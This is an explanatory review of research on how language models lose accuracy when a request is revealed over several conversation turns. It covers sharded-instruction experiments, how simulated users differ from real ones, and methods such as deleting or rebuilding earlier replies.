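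If only reliability has fallen, a user who retries a failed task will often succeed, but if aptitude has fallen, the model can no longer do four of the ten tasks and retrying them is a waste of time.

The two percentile measures are crude when scores can only be 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so it gets perfect aptitude and the worst possible unreliability whether it usually succeeds or usually fails. If a model's chance of success fell from 95% to 50% on every instruction, its aptitude would barely change but its unreliability would rise sharply. A large rise in unreliability therefore means that failures are scattered across runs of the same instructions and that few instructions have become impossible, but the typical run may still be poor.

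### How far scores fell

GPT-4o's results show how the 39% figure comes about.

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SHARDED as a share of FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 | 69% |
| Database queries | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 | 45% |
| Function calls | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 | 68% |
| Table captions | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 | 49% |
| Mathematics | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 | 72% |
| Summaries | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 | 44% |

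The six shares in the last column average 58%, so GPT-4o's mean relative drop was 42%. The same calculation for all 15 models gives an average drop of 39%.

The paper's introduction instead gives the fall as 25 points, from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of only 28%. The 39% is higher partly because it averages relative drops, so GPT-4o's loss of 13 points on summaries counts for more than its loss of 26 points in mathematics. The 90 and 65 also look like round numbers for strong models on the right-or-wrong tasks, since no model averaged more than about 78% over all six tasks even with the full instruction. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-4.1 went from 94% to 63% and GPT-4o from 93% to 59%. These pairs are more useful than the 39% for estimating how often a conversation that should have worked will fail.

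Every model did worse on every task it attempted. The average drop ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo 2 13B. Even the strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both lost about 36%. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fared no better, with DeepSeek-R1 losing 39%.

Scores fell much more on some tasks than on others, so a model's average drop is of little help in choosing an assistant for a particular job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 84% of its score on Python functions but only 35% on function calls. No model got more than about half of the sharded database queries right.

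Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th percentile score fell from 83 to 71, and its 10th percentile score fell from 70 to 20. The more capable models were also more consistent when given full instructions, but in sharded conversations they were about as unreliable as the rest.

One of the paper's transcripts shows Llama 3.1 8B failing to work out the calories in Andrew's pastries. At first the model had no details about the pastries, so it made up four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and gave each a calorie count. The simulated user then mentioned 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and a normal roll has 600 and a normal muffin 450. The model correctly calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls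 and 45,000 for the muffins, one turn apart. Its final answer no longer included the invented croissant, but it also left out the cinnamon rolls, giving 45,000 instead of 85,000.

### Other explanations for the drop

Rewording the instructions as shards accounts for little of the drop in SHARDED scores, since CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. The researchers had already discarded instructions that failed a similar check, so the high CONCAT average partly reflects selection. The comparison between CONCAT and SHARDED is still fair because both used the same remaining instructions. The smallest models scored only 86–92% of FULL on CONCAT, so the wording does explain some of their drop.

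Another worry is that people rarely talk in such small pieces. To test whether this matters, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight shards each, merged the shards step by step into versions with one to eight pieces, and ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on every version. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o-mini were 32, 45 and 56.

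They conclude that once an instruction is split into at least two pieces, the size of the pieces makes no major difference. This seems too strong for GPT-4o, whose 10th-percentile score was 38 with two pieces and 19 with eight. They also point out a confound, which is that most instructions in the main experiment had three to five shards, so one with eight is unusually complicated. Sending half of it first still leaves out four details, while an employee who types "Chart last quarter's sales" and then "Split it by region" leaves out only one. The experiment shows that two turns can be enough to cause a large drop on a complicated task, but not that every two-turn exchange causes one.

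A third possibility is that long conversations are hard for models. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) cites the sharding work as the only research to link the length of a conversation with failure. But SHARDED has more turns than FULL, and its early turns also lack details that the answer depends on. A small translation experiment helps to separate these two differences. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, over five turns, and each time the assistant had to translate everything so far into English. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the whole document at once and 40.9 in pieces, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. The scoring method mostly counts words and phrases shared with a human translation, so it could miss subtle faults. Still, neither model's score fell when the document came in pieces. Each new piece added to the earlier translation without overturning it, whereas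 the news about melting overturns the earlier work on the snowballs.

Finally, randomness in word choice seems to explain only part of the erratic results. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should nearly always pick the most likely next word. Laban and colleagues ran 40 instructions twenty times each at different temperatures. In FULL, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In SHARDED, lowering it from 1 to 0 for both the assistant and the simulated user cut GPT-4o's unreliability only from 41.0 to 29.7 points, and GPT-4o-mini's from 49.8 to 30.5.

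Some of the unreliability therefore comes from random sampling, but most of GPT-4o's remains at temperature zero. Even at that setting, tiny rounding differences in the hardware occasionally change a word. This rarely matters in a single answer, but in a conversation, a different word in the first reply can lead the simulated user to reveal a different shard next, and the two runs then become increasingly different.

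### Restating the request

If scattering details across the conversation causes the trouble, repeating them should help. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats everything said so far with each new detail. In RECAP, the conversation runs as in SHARDED, and then the user sends one more message saying that the assistant's earlier solutions were wrong, listing all the details and asking it to try again. The scores are averages over the four right-or-wrong tasks.

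| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

SNOWBALL recovered 18% of the points that GPT-4o lost between FULL and SHARDED, and 31% of those that GPT-4o-mini lost. RECAP recovered about half, but it isn't a practical remedy because nobody knows during a real conversation which message will be the last.

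GPT-4o scored 14 points lower on RECAP than on CONCAT, even though RECAP's last message contains all the details, just as CONCAT's only message does. The difference is that RECAP's list follows a conversation that includes the model's own wrong answers. Losing track of something the user typed five turns earlier can't explain the lower score, because the last message repeats it.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start again when a chat goes wrong. The user can ask the model to list everything they have told it, then paste the list into a new conversation. The CONCAT scores support this advice, but the lists in CONCAT were complete and accurate, whereas a list the model writes in the middle of a muddled chat could include its own misreading. If the employee's assistant has taken "last quarter" to mean January to March, its list may well repeat that mistake, so the user should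 read it before pasting it.

Warning the model helped much less. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's standing instructions saying that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification. Its average score rose from 59.1% to 60.2%. Scores rose by about 7 points on Python functions and fell by 6 points on function calls.

Training had a far larger effect. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) studied five small open models that scored at least 31% lower on mathematics problems when the problems were sharded than when they came in a single message. They first trained each model on conversations in which the assistant holds off answering, or asks for a missing detail, until it has everything it needs. This alone made the models too inclined to hold off, so a second stage used two copies of each model. One copy saw all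 the shards in a list, the other received them over several turns, and the training pushed the second copy's final answer towards the first's.

After training, the models' sharded scores were 92–100% of what they had originally scored with the shards in one message. They also used up to a third fewer words or word fragments. The second stage didn't rely on a stronger model, so the models must already have been able to solve these problems but failed to do so in conversation. It is not yet clear how well the habit suits real users. In the training conversations, every turn before the last lacked something essential, and the missing detail always came later. A person who has said all they intend to say would find it tiresome to be asked for more.

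### Adding details and correcting mistakes

The simulated user adds details but hardly ever objects to an answer. When the assistant replies "three hours", the user mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, without saying that the answer ignored the melting. It would have said much the same if the assistant had not replied. Laban and colleagues noticed only a few corrections in the conversations they inspected, such as "No, I want to sort in XYZ way", and the prompt did not encourage them.

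The experiment therefore tests gradual disclosure, not repair. In SHARDED, the assistant has to work out for itself that the new detail makes its last answer wrong, whereas a user who types "No, I meant the fiscal quarter" tells it so directly. RECAP is a little closer to repair because its last message rejects the earlier answers, but that message doesn't identify what the model misunderstood.

The early turns also differ from the ambiguous requests in single-turn tests. The opening snowball question has only one sensible reading, but it contains no numbers, so any figure the assistant gives is invented. "Chart last quarter's sales" has two readings, so a guess has a fair chance of being right. An assistant may therefore be right to guess at a chart despite the mathematics results. Some of the other tasks are more like the chart. For example, an assistant can make a reasonable start from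 a request for a 35-minute playlist with some Taylor Swift.

How often models ask clarifying questions also depends on the task. On Laban and colleagues' database and function-call tasks, models mostly attempted an answer in the first turn. On the caption and summary tasks, the software counted every reply as an answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied sharding to questions answered using retrieved documents, and found that 44% of the assistant's replies were answer attempts and 41% were clarifying questions.

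The scoring rewards guessing, because a sharded conversation earns the score of its best attempt. An assistant that answers after each of the five snowball shards gets five chances, while one that waits for all the details gets one. If the assistant happens to say "five hours" before it has heard about the melting, the software ends the conversation and awards full marks. A real user has no answer key and would carry on, and the assistant's next reply might be wrong. *MAIGO* (2026) reuses the sharded conversations but scores only the final answer.

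Laban and colleagues argue that this leniency strengthens their finding, since scores fell in spite of it. Their argument holds for the size of the drop, but the scores are a poor guide to whether an assistant should guess or ask, because a wrong guess loses no marks in itself, even when the user has to read four wrong answers before a right one. On the mathematics, Python, database and function-call tasks, the software also doesn't score a reply that gives several conditional answers, such as "three hours if none melt, longer if some do", though that may be the most helpful reply to a user who has not yet mentioned the melting. Even under rules that favour guessing, conversations on the mathematics and Python tasks went better when the first attempt came later.

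### Newer models

The models in the experiment date from March 2024 to April 2025. In February 2026, Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average drop was 33%, down from 39%. Results improved most on Python, where some models lost only 10–20%.

The progress may be smaller than the difference between those two numbers. The original 39% drop compares SHARDED with FULL, but The Decoder describes the new test as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT. Measured against CONCAT, the original models' drop was about 36%. The Decoder's headline also misleadingly attributes the loss to chatting "too long", when two turns were enough to produce a large drop in the original work.

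In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026), Queen and Zou retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that measure, 22 had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Another 17 had weakened but not expired, including difficulty with "multi-turn instructions". That label may not refer specifically to sharded conversations, but the result is consistent with the rerun, in which the drop was smaller but still substantial.

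A current model will probably do worse when a complicated request arrives in pieces, but probably not by 39%. The size of the drop will depend on the task, and for Python functions it may already be modest. Real conversations could also be harder than the ones tested. Laban suspects scores would fall further if users changed their minds along the way, and *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests this by adding such changes to sharded conversations.

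## How simulated users differ from real ones

The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' experiment reveals the task one piece at a time, rarely objects to an answer, and continues until the assistant gets the answer right or the pieces run out. Real people may behave quite differently, and whether they would see the same drop in quality depends on how much they leave out of their first message and what they do after a bad reply.

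### What people leave out of a first message

People often leave out details that matter. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) drew 600 English requests at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used a language model to sort them by how much was missing. The model classified more than 23% as critically underspecified, meaning a good answer would be difficult without the missing facts. One person asked for places to park near 72nd Street. Another wrote that a friend barely talked to them any more and they didn't know why.

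This figure is rough because the classifier had to infer what the user needed from the request alone. Herlihy and colleagues tested the classifier on requests they had generated themselves and didn't check its results with the people who wrote the real ones. They suspect that newcomers leave out more than the OpenAssistant users, many of whom had experience writing prompts. Still, if the figure is about right, roughly three requests in four contained enough for a good answer, and the sharding results don't apply to those unless the user adds something later.

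Researchers need to know what a person wanted before they can tell what the person left out, and one way to know is to assign the task. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave online workers multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and had them find the answers by chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The workers earned ten cents extra for each correct answer and could use the chatbot however they liked, as long as they sent it at least one message. Both models also answered the same 396 questions without a user, given the full text of each.

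Only 34% of the conversations went the way an ordinary benchmark assumes, with the user typing the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. The share of users who typed out the whole question could be higher, since some may have typed it and then rejected the model's answer.

GPT-4o did worse with users than alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had got right in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first message was not a close copy of the question. Many of these users asked a related but different question, often leaving out critical information.

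This is good evidence that the sharding results reflect a real problem, because nobody told these people to leave anything out. But people also helped. Llama did better with users on 44% of the questions and worse on 39%. When users correctly answered questions that the model alone nearly always failed, the model had supplied the answer only about half the time. Some of the other correct answers must be lucky guesses, but others came from users who spotted the model's mistake. A simulated user that only hands over shards can't correct the model like this. Users also narrowed the gap between the two models, from 25 points when the models worked alone to between 5 and 9.

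### How often users correct, rephrase or start again

The workers in that study had a finished question to copy from. Logs of ordinary chats show what people do when the task is their own. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label turns in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access. On average, 18% of the users' turns were repairs, such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", and 5% were reformulations, which make the same request in other words. In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%.

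The split between repairs and reformulations is doubtful. Shaikh and colleagues also say that another figure, 10.7%, is higher than the rate of repair within conversations. This is inconsistent with the 18% average unless the rate in WildChat was far lower or the two percentages are swapped. Their category of repair also includes more than corrections of misreadings, such as the complaint "Just give me the story, nothing else." Even so, users seem to have been trying to correct something in around a fifth of their turns, whereas the simulated user in the sharding experiment almost never did. The simulation is probably too harsh in this respect, because a real user would often tell the assistant that its answer was wrong.

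Giving up is much harder to count, because someone who closes the window in frustration leaves the same log as someone who got what they wanted. Among WildChat users with more than one conversation, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rephrasing something they had asked in the previous 30 minutes. This is the nearest measure, but it counts people who abandoned a conversation and then returned to the task.

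Corrections and reformulations also tended to cluster. The chance that a WildChat user's turn was one or the other was 12% at the start of a conversation, but 30% straight after another such turn. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. An assistant that misunderstands the user and doesn't recover would produce this pattern, but so would a difficult task or a fussy user.

The wording of a request only weakly predicts how the user will respond to the reply. Shaikh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict from a user's message alone whether the user's next turn would build on the reply, clarify something or try to fix a misunderstanding. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a problem for single-turn ambiguity tests because their labels depend on the wording alone.

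The assistants in the logs ask few questions. Shaikh and colleagues report that language models were three times less likely than people to clarify and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up question. The first figure compares the models with their own users, who clarified in 6% of turns, against 2% for the models. People playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so this difference reflects less badly on the models than it first appears to.

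The second comparison is more convincing. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the language models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The people who checked the labels often disagreed at first about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, so it may be best to count the two together. By that count, human assistants seem to have asked considerably more questions than the models did. The human assistants' tasks may explain some of the difference, since booking a hotel room, for example, requires asking for the dates.

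### How quickly people reveal what they want

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly users reveal what they want. They took WildChat conversations with at least two user turns, used language models to list the separate things each user wanted, and recorded the turns in which each one came up. They then gave several recent models a summary of what the user wanted and told them to play the user.

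| | Real users | Models told to play the user |
|---|---|---|
| Share of details in the first turn | 56% | 70–77% |
| Turns that only repeat earlier details | 33% | 36–57% |
| Turns with no detail of the request | 7% | 4–24% |
| Median words per detail | 34 | 77–190 |

The first row covers only two of the six models and only conversations of up to six turns, while the other rows cover all six models. A model playing the user tends to write a long, thorough first message and then repeat itself. The assistant therefore gets more information at the start than most people would give it, so its early answers will look better than they should.

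The sharding experiment has the opposite fault, because its simulated user reveals too little at first. Most instructions were split into three to five shards, so the first message held only a fifth to a third of them. Shards aren't quite the same unit as Gul and colleagues' details, but real users were clearly quicker to say what they wanted. They also spent a third of their turns repeating themselves. When Laban and colleagues had their simulated user in each turn repeat everything it had already said, GPT-4o regained about a fifth of the points it had lost. Some of the measured drop therefore comes from a simulated user who gives information unusually slowly and never repeats any of it. It is hard to tell how much, because GPT-4o also did badly when complicated instructions came in only two shards.

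The 56% figure is too low for users in general because the sample excludes people who typed a complete request and left after one answer, and each of them would have counted as 100%.

It also mixes several kinds of behaviour, because the list of what each user wanted came from the finished conversation. If an employee asks for a sales chart and thinks of splitting it by region only after seeing it, the split counts as a detail missing from the first turn. The remaining 44% is therefore not all gradual disclosure. And if an employee wanted regional figures but gave up before asking for them, those figures would not be on the list. Real users covered 96% of their lists by the end, but a list made from what they typed could hardly give any other result.

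### Training a model to play the user

Assistant models make poor simulated users partly because they are trained to be helpful. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in 61% of cases. A test with such a user could credit the assistant with the simulated user's work. GPT-4o-mini tried to answer in only 20% of cases. It also played the user in the sharding experiment, where its instructions limited it to revealing shards.

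Naous and colleagues trained a small model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. It tried to answer the assistant's question in only 6% of cases. They then tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 mathematics and Python tasks, with ten simulated conversations per task. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Laban and colleagues had measured scores between these two, 61% on Python and 68% on mathematics, with a simulated user that revealed one shard of the task per turn, although the samples differ.

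Naous and colleagues conclude that assistants struggle more when the user is realistic. But part of the drop could be explained by missing information, since UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, while GPT-4o conveyed 85%. UserLM-8b also made up extra demands far more often than GPT-4o (44% against 1%), such as naming the function "rabbit" or avoiding Python's built-in functions for minimum and maximum. Real users make such demands too, but the scoring program checks answers only against the original task. If it checks for a different function name, an assistant that obeys the user will fail.

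Gul and colleagues later measured UserLM-8b on more varied tasks and found that it conveyed only 64% of what it should have. They warn that omissions by a simulated user can make the assistant appear to fail. They trained their own model, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for conveying the whole task, writing messages that a second model could not tell from a person's, ending the conversation at the right point and avoiding basic faults such as copying out the task description. By their measure, 46% of its conversations were both faithful to the task and natural, compared with 13% for UserLM-8b and 7% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The measure is imperfect, since real conversations passed only 80% of the time, but UserLM-2.0 is the better choice for repeating Naous and colleagues' experiment.

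Comparing a simulated user's results with people's results on the same tasks would be better still. Chang and colleagues did this. Before training, their GPT-4o simulator greatly overestimated how often people would get the right answer, because it didn't make their mistakes. They then trained it on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the others. The correlation between its accuracy and that of people working with GPT-4o rose from 0.41 to 0.63, a large improvement that still leaves about 60% of the variation between questions unexplained.

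### Is the measured drop too small or too large?

Laban and colleagues believe that their experiment understates the problem. Their simulated user always states the goal in the first message, stays until the assistant has found the right answer or received every detail, and has a solvable task. Real users misunderstand terms, lose patience and sometimes want the impossible. However, they concede that the small pieces, or shards, in which the simulated user reveals details are unrealistic and may work against the assistant.

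Real conversations probably do fail more often than simulated ones for these reasons, but it doesn't follow that the gap between one message and several is larger than the measured one. If a user never mentions that the snowballs melt, the assistant will get the sum wrong however many turns the conversation has, because it lacks the information, not because it lost track of something the user said.

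The simulated user also appears to cause some of the failures. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) mainly proposes a way to edit the conversation before the assistant replies, but its appendix reports that researchers read transcripts of sharded conversations and found that the simulated user sometimes altered a constraint or dropped a critical detail when rewording a shard. The original CONCAT control can't detect this, because it tests the shards before the simulated user rewords them.

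The researchers then took problems that the assistant had failed and asked GPT-5 whether the user's messages contained enough information to solve them. GPT-5 judged the information insufficient for 3 of 23 mathematics problems, 6 of 25 Python problems and none of 25 database problems. All the problems checked were among those the assistant failed most often, so the rate over all problems is probably lower, but GPT-5 tended to flag only clear cases and may have missed others.

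In their own review of several hundred conversations, Laban and colleagues found errors that hurt the assistant in fewer than 2% of cases. That is compatible with the other check, because the nine faulty problems make up about 3% of the 310 in the three full sets. Faults this rare can still explain a noticeable share of the failures, especially on Python.

Some of the scoring was also unfair. In the function-call tasks, assistants sometimes left out calls they had given in an earlier turn, and the software marked the new answer as incomplete. A real user who had asked for Taylor Swift and then added Maroon 5 might have been happy with a reply that added only the second artist. The researchers changed the instructions so that the assistant would repeat every call.

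Even with revised instructions, the drop in score could be large. On all 107 database problems, GPT-5.4-mini scored 94% with the full question and 56% in conversation. It scored only 64% when the researchers joined the pieces into one message. In contrast, GPT-4o had almost matched its full-question score on Laban and colleagues' CONCAT version of the database task. Perhaps the joined message contained the simulated user's rewordings instead of the reviewed shards. If so, wording caused most of the loss on these problems, and GPT-5's check did not detect it.

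A simulated user can also make a test too easy by summing up at the end. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-122B carried out 100 tasks in settings such as deliveries and travel booking while a simulated user revised or withdrew some of the requirements. In the original script, the user restated the final requirements in the closing turns.

| | Average score | Tasks fully completed |
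|---|---|---|
| Final requirements given directly | 0.697 | 19% |
| Requirements changed, then restated at the end | 0.720 | 19% |
| Requirements changed, not restated | 0.594 | 19% |

The restatement removed the whole gap in the average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks. A researcher who used only the original script would have concluded that changes of mind did no harm. This result may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one model and the share of tasks that model fully completed did not change. In the sharding experiment, a final list of all the details recovered only about half of the loss.

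Real users probably fall between these two scripts. Gul and colleagues found that they often repeat themselves, but a user who types "I said the fiscal quarter" repeats only one of the details the chart needs. A test could include both kinds of ending and report them separately, since an assistant that succeeds only after a full summary leaves the user to keep track of the details.

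## Why a model's early wrong answers affect its later ones

On every turn of an ordinary chat, the software sends the model the whole transcript, including the model's earlier replies, and the model writes its next reply from that text. An early wrong answer is therefore part of the input to every later answer.

Suppose an assistant is told only that Jay wants to know when he will be ready for a snowball fight. It needs numbers to give a time, so it assumes that he makes 30 snowballs an hour and needs 90, and replies that making 90 will take three hours. The user then mentions that Jay makes 20 an hour. The transcript now contains the user's speed and the assistant's made-up target. If the assistant treats both as facts, it divides 90 by 20 and replies that making 90 will take four and a half hours. Repeating the 90 makes it look even more like part of the original problem.

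The user's silence can make this worse. People usually show they accept an answer by carrying on, so when a user moves on to the next detail, the assistant has some reason to think they have accepted the 90.

The same thing happens in real chats. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complicated data, and three turns later typed "use t-SNE instead". The model switched to t-SNE, a rival method, but kept a setting from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Without the old reply in the transcript, it wrote correct code.

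### Early answers and low scores

Laban and colleagues looked for this pattern in the logs of their sharded conversations. They grouped the conversations by how far in the model first attempted an answer. Only the mathematics and Python tasks had enough variation in timing for this comparison.

| First answer attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
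| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when they first attempted an answer in the last fifth of the conversation than when they did so in the first fifth. Scores did not always rise steadily, however. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 66.4 in the fourth fifth to 50.2 in the last, and OLMo 2 dropped from 47.3 to 26.4.

This is a correlation, and some of it could come from how the groups were formed. A first-turn answer to a three-shard problem comes a third of the way through the conversation, so it can't fall in the first fifth. Only conversations of five or more turns can have an attempt that early, and those tend to involve the more complicated problems.

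The stopping rule may add to this, because a right answer ends the conversation. If Laban and colleagues counted the turns each conversation actually had, a correct first attempt was always in the last turn and therefore in the last fifth, so every first attempt in the other groups was wrong. If they counted the turns the conversation could have had, this problem disappears.

Another confound is that whatever makes a model overlook missing information and answer too early may also make it get the problem wrong. But models that answer early get more attempts, and the scoring counts the best one, which should have raised their scores. Some of the difference is probably real, but the table can't show how much.

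The logs contain two other signs that models build on their old answers. In the Python, database and summary tasks, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the full instruction, but later attempts were longer. By the end, answers on the four tasks that Laban and colleagues measured were 20–300% longer than answers to the same request in one message. We would expect this if a model patches its old answer instead of starting again, although only the longest and least successful conversations reach a seventh or eighth attempt. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected what the user had said in between.

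### Deleting the old answers

*MAIGO* reports a test of whether old answers cause the trouble, using Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers took finished sharded conversations, kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply twice, once with its earlier replies in the transcript and once without them.

| Task | Old answers kept | Old answers deleted | Full instruction in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
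| Function calls | 16.8% | 54.5% | 82.2% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics | 60.2% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| Python functions | 74.4% | 79.9% | 84.8% |

The last column comes from separate runs, so the comparison with it is rough. On average, deletion recovered about half of what the model lost by getting the request in pieces. The gain on Python could be chance, but the other three gains are too large to be chance. Since the user's messages were identical, the model's own words must have caused the difference. This fits the RECAP result, in which GPT-4o did worse when given a complete list of details after a failed conversation than when given the list alone.

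The effect is smaller in a broader, more recent test. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 sharded conversations, using five models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The average score rose 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7. Getting the request in pieces had lowered the five models' scores by 14 to 22 points, so the replacement recovered roughly a seventh of the loss.

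That average combines large effects in both directions. Replacing the old replies raised scores by 22 points on function calls but lowered them by 13 on Python. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower without its old replies. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals would happen if the model just tried again, but chance can't easily explain why scores rose so much on function calls and fell on Python. Python scores may have fallen because the old code was often a sound start. The placeholder may also have done some harm, since a model might be less likely to write a complete program after five replies of "Acknowledged".

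Length doesn't explain the effect. Deleting replies shortens the transcript, which may itself help models, so Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each placeholder had as many words as the reply it replaced. In the 264 conversations where they compared short and long placeholders, the short ones raised scores by 6.9 points and the long ones by 6.8.

Huang and colleagues tried a similar control on real conversations, with less convincing results. A judge model found that GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply in 104 of 729 turns, or 14%. Most often it stuck to the content or style of an old reply despite a new instruction. The researchers took 96 cases of the three most common kinds and replaced the old replies with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code of the same length. The judge found no carry-over in GPT-5.2's new answers, but this was almost guaranteed,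 because a model can't repeat a false claim from a reply that has been removed. In one new answer, though, GPT-5.2 apologized for its "earlier replies", which it called "unrelated garbage text", so it had mistaken the filler for its own work.

To find which replies lower the score, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. This figure is probably too high, because results vary from run to run, and the researchers had picked bad runs and given each about six more chances. When they repeated 60 of the largest effects twice, only 43 came out the same way every time. Most replacements (58%) changed nothing, and 11% made the result worse. The age of the replaced reply made almost no difference, so a rule such as "drop everything older than three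 turns" is unlikely to work well.

### When later turns need the old answers

Deleting the assistant's earlier replies works best when the user's messages contain everything the assistant needs, as they do by design in sharded tasks. In an ordinary chat, an employee may type "Make the second chart bigger", which is meaningless without the assistant's earlier charts.

Even so, real chats depend less on old replies than one might expect. Huang and colleagues took 350 conversations of five to ten rounds from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareLM. Four models wrote new replies with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 compared the results. About 36% of the users' follow-up messages made sense on their own. Deleting all the assistant's messages lowered quality modestly, and replacing each with a one-sentence summary often gave better replies than keeping them in full. Deleting the user's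 earlier messages as well made the replies much worse.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes a way to remove the bad parts of the history without losing the rest. The method, AC3, runs a second model, the analyser, before the assistant replies. The analyser first reads only the user's messages and writes out the request as it now stands. It then reads the whole conversation and lists what the assistant has got right and wrong. In one version, Reset, the software discards the conversation whenever the analyser finds a serious problem, and gives the assistant the updated request, the list of what it got right and the user's latest message.

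The results depend on how much the later turns need the earlier ones.

| Test | Full history | Old answers deleted | Request rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded database queries, all 107 problems (GPT-5.4-mini) | 56.1% | 69.2% | 75.7% |
| Four sharded tasks, difficult problems (GPT-5.4) | 60.4% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
| CollabLLM, mathematics and programming (GPT-5.4) | 55.0% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| tau2-bench, telephone support (GPT-5.4) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% |

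The first row is the best evidence for rebuilding because it covers every problem. The same model scored 94% on these problems when given the full question, so AC3 recovered about half of the loss and deletion recovered about a third. On all 100 Python problems, AC3 raised the score from 83% to 92%. The second row uses problems that models had often failed before, and scores on such problems tend to rise on a second try no matter what the researchers change.

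In CollabLLM, a simulated user starts with a vague request and the conversation develops more freely. The differences in that row are at most three problems out of 40. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AC3 beat the full history by 15 points on the programming tasks in each of three runs, but with Kimi-K2.6 it made almost no difference overall.

Deletion fails completely on tau2-bench, shown in the last row. In this test, the assistant works for a telephone company and helps a customer whose service isn't working. It runs checks on the line and the account, and the results appear only in its own part of the transcript. When those results are deleted, the assistant repeats the same checks until it runs out of steps. It solved no tasks in 170 scored attempts across three models. AC3 avoids this failure because the analyser also records the state of the customer's service, but no version of AC3 beat the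 full history with any of the three models. On present evidence, keeping the full transcript is the safest choice for a task like this.

AC3 was also tested on real WildChat conversations, which have no answer key. GPT-5-mini preferred AC3's replies to the alternatives in 72–92% of comparisons. But when three other models judged a set of replies, they preferred plain deletion to Reset, so the result reflects the choice of judge as much as the method.

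Some of the gain on sharded tasks may also have come simply from the assistant copying solutions that the analyser had worked out. In mathematics, 47% of the analyser's notes already contained the answer, and AC3 gave no improvement on the remaining problems. On Python and database problems, the notes almost never contained the answer, but the gain remained.

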